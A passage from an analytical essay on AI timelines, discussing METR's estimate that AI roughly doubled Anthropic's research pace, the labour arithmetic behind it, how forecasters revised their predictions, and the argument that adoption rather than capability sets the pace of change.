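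Even if all of those conditions hold, the data do not rule out Kokotajlo's original setting of 8 points per doubling, which falls within the new rate's 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8. The choice of measure also matters, because the models' final scores showed no clear break and the fast growth in the compute multiplier comes partly from its units. The simulation's median of 2028.9 depends heavily on one number that nobody yet knows well.

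*TasteVal* also applied its rate to a model by Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could keep improving its own algorithms without help. For this to happen, research effort must grow by about 17% with each point on Epoch's index, and they had estimated about 9%. Better judgment makes experiments up to 16% more productive per point, enough to meet the condition across most of the range they consider plausible. But that requires AI to direct every experiment and the company to spend nothing on human researchers. If people still receive a third of the research budget, the condition holds only in the upper half of the range, and it fails completely once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

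### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The two sides expected different answers to the question of whether AI already speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to answer it. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmark results, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

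METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Reasoning models had already sped up progress for much of that earlier period. If the estimate is right, Anthropic's progress sped up a second time, which is hard to explain as the last part of a one-time gain from RLVR.

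The estimate is fragile, however. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up applies only to the current pace, since other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

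Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind that 80% because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR was free to publish its conclusions, and it disclosed how much Anthropic had removed.

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the steps. Models improve through more training computation and through better algorithms. If each had supplied half of the old growth, and computation is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. In a simple economic model in which the two matter equally, progress goes with the square root of labour:

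speed of progress in algorithms = √(labour × computation for experiments)

Tripling the speed with the same experiments then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to perhaps 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about 12 times, but programmers have overestimated their speed-ups before.

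Small differences in the first number lead to very large differences in the result. The table shows the equal-halves version applied to METR's range, on the assumption that AI caused the whole speed-up.

| Overall progress | Progress in algorithms | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

The range runs from AI as a useful assistant to AI that does the work of a research staff many times larger than any company could hire, and METR's published evidence cannot rule out either end.

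### How forecasters responded

*AI 2027* changed its forecasts within a week. It converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, five months ahead of its scenario. In November Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

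Less than three months earlier, the simulation had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. An observation that surprising means either the simulation or the measurement is wrong. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it was not. Starting from 4%, the chance that it is real rises to only 25%. If the 10% were 3% instead, the chance would be 53%. Lifland and colleagues also had good reason to doubt their simulation, and they drew on other evidence, but much of the revision depends on trusting an estimate whose best support is secret.

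Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. That method assumes the 1.7 figure is correct, so it no longer supports the early date if the true figure is closer to 1.2.

Others also shortened their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel had come to expect superintelligence by 2030. In December 2025 he had thought human-level learning on the job was five to ten years away. Many people remained sceptical. Benson-Tilsen has little reason to change his view, because he had said in advance that the companies could work three times as fast on the wrong thing. METR's result is therefore strong evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but it does little to answer doubts about where that research leads.

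Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. One possible bottleneck is unreliability on longer research tasks, since OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

### When capability is not the limit

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November 2026, the same day as Lifland and colleagues' revision, and took a different view of what determines the pace. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on the time people and organisations need to change than on capability.

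Much of this is compatible with a short timeline, because forecasts of capability and adoption are about different events. A model that could do every office job might exist in 2028, but most offices might take many more years to reorganise their work, settle who is responsible for mistakes and learn which results to trust. Demski and *AI 2027* define their milestones by what AI can do. Predicting when jobs will disappear also requires a forecast of adoption.

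The main disagreement is about AI research itself. AI companies can use their own models immediately and have strong reasons to reorganise around them, so slow institutions elsewhere would do little to delay the loop in which AI improves AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take that loop seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. METR's assessment cannot refute this because it mostly measured performance on tasks with checkable answers.

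Revenue is some evidence against the slowest versions of their view. In 2025, AI companies earned about twice what forecasters expected. Nine months after its release, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. But programmers can adopt a new tool on their own and test its work within minutes, which is much harder for a hospital or a court.
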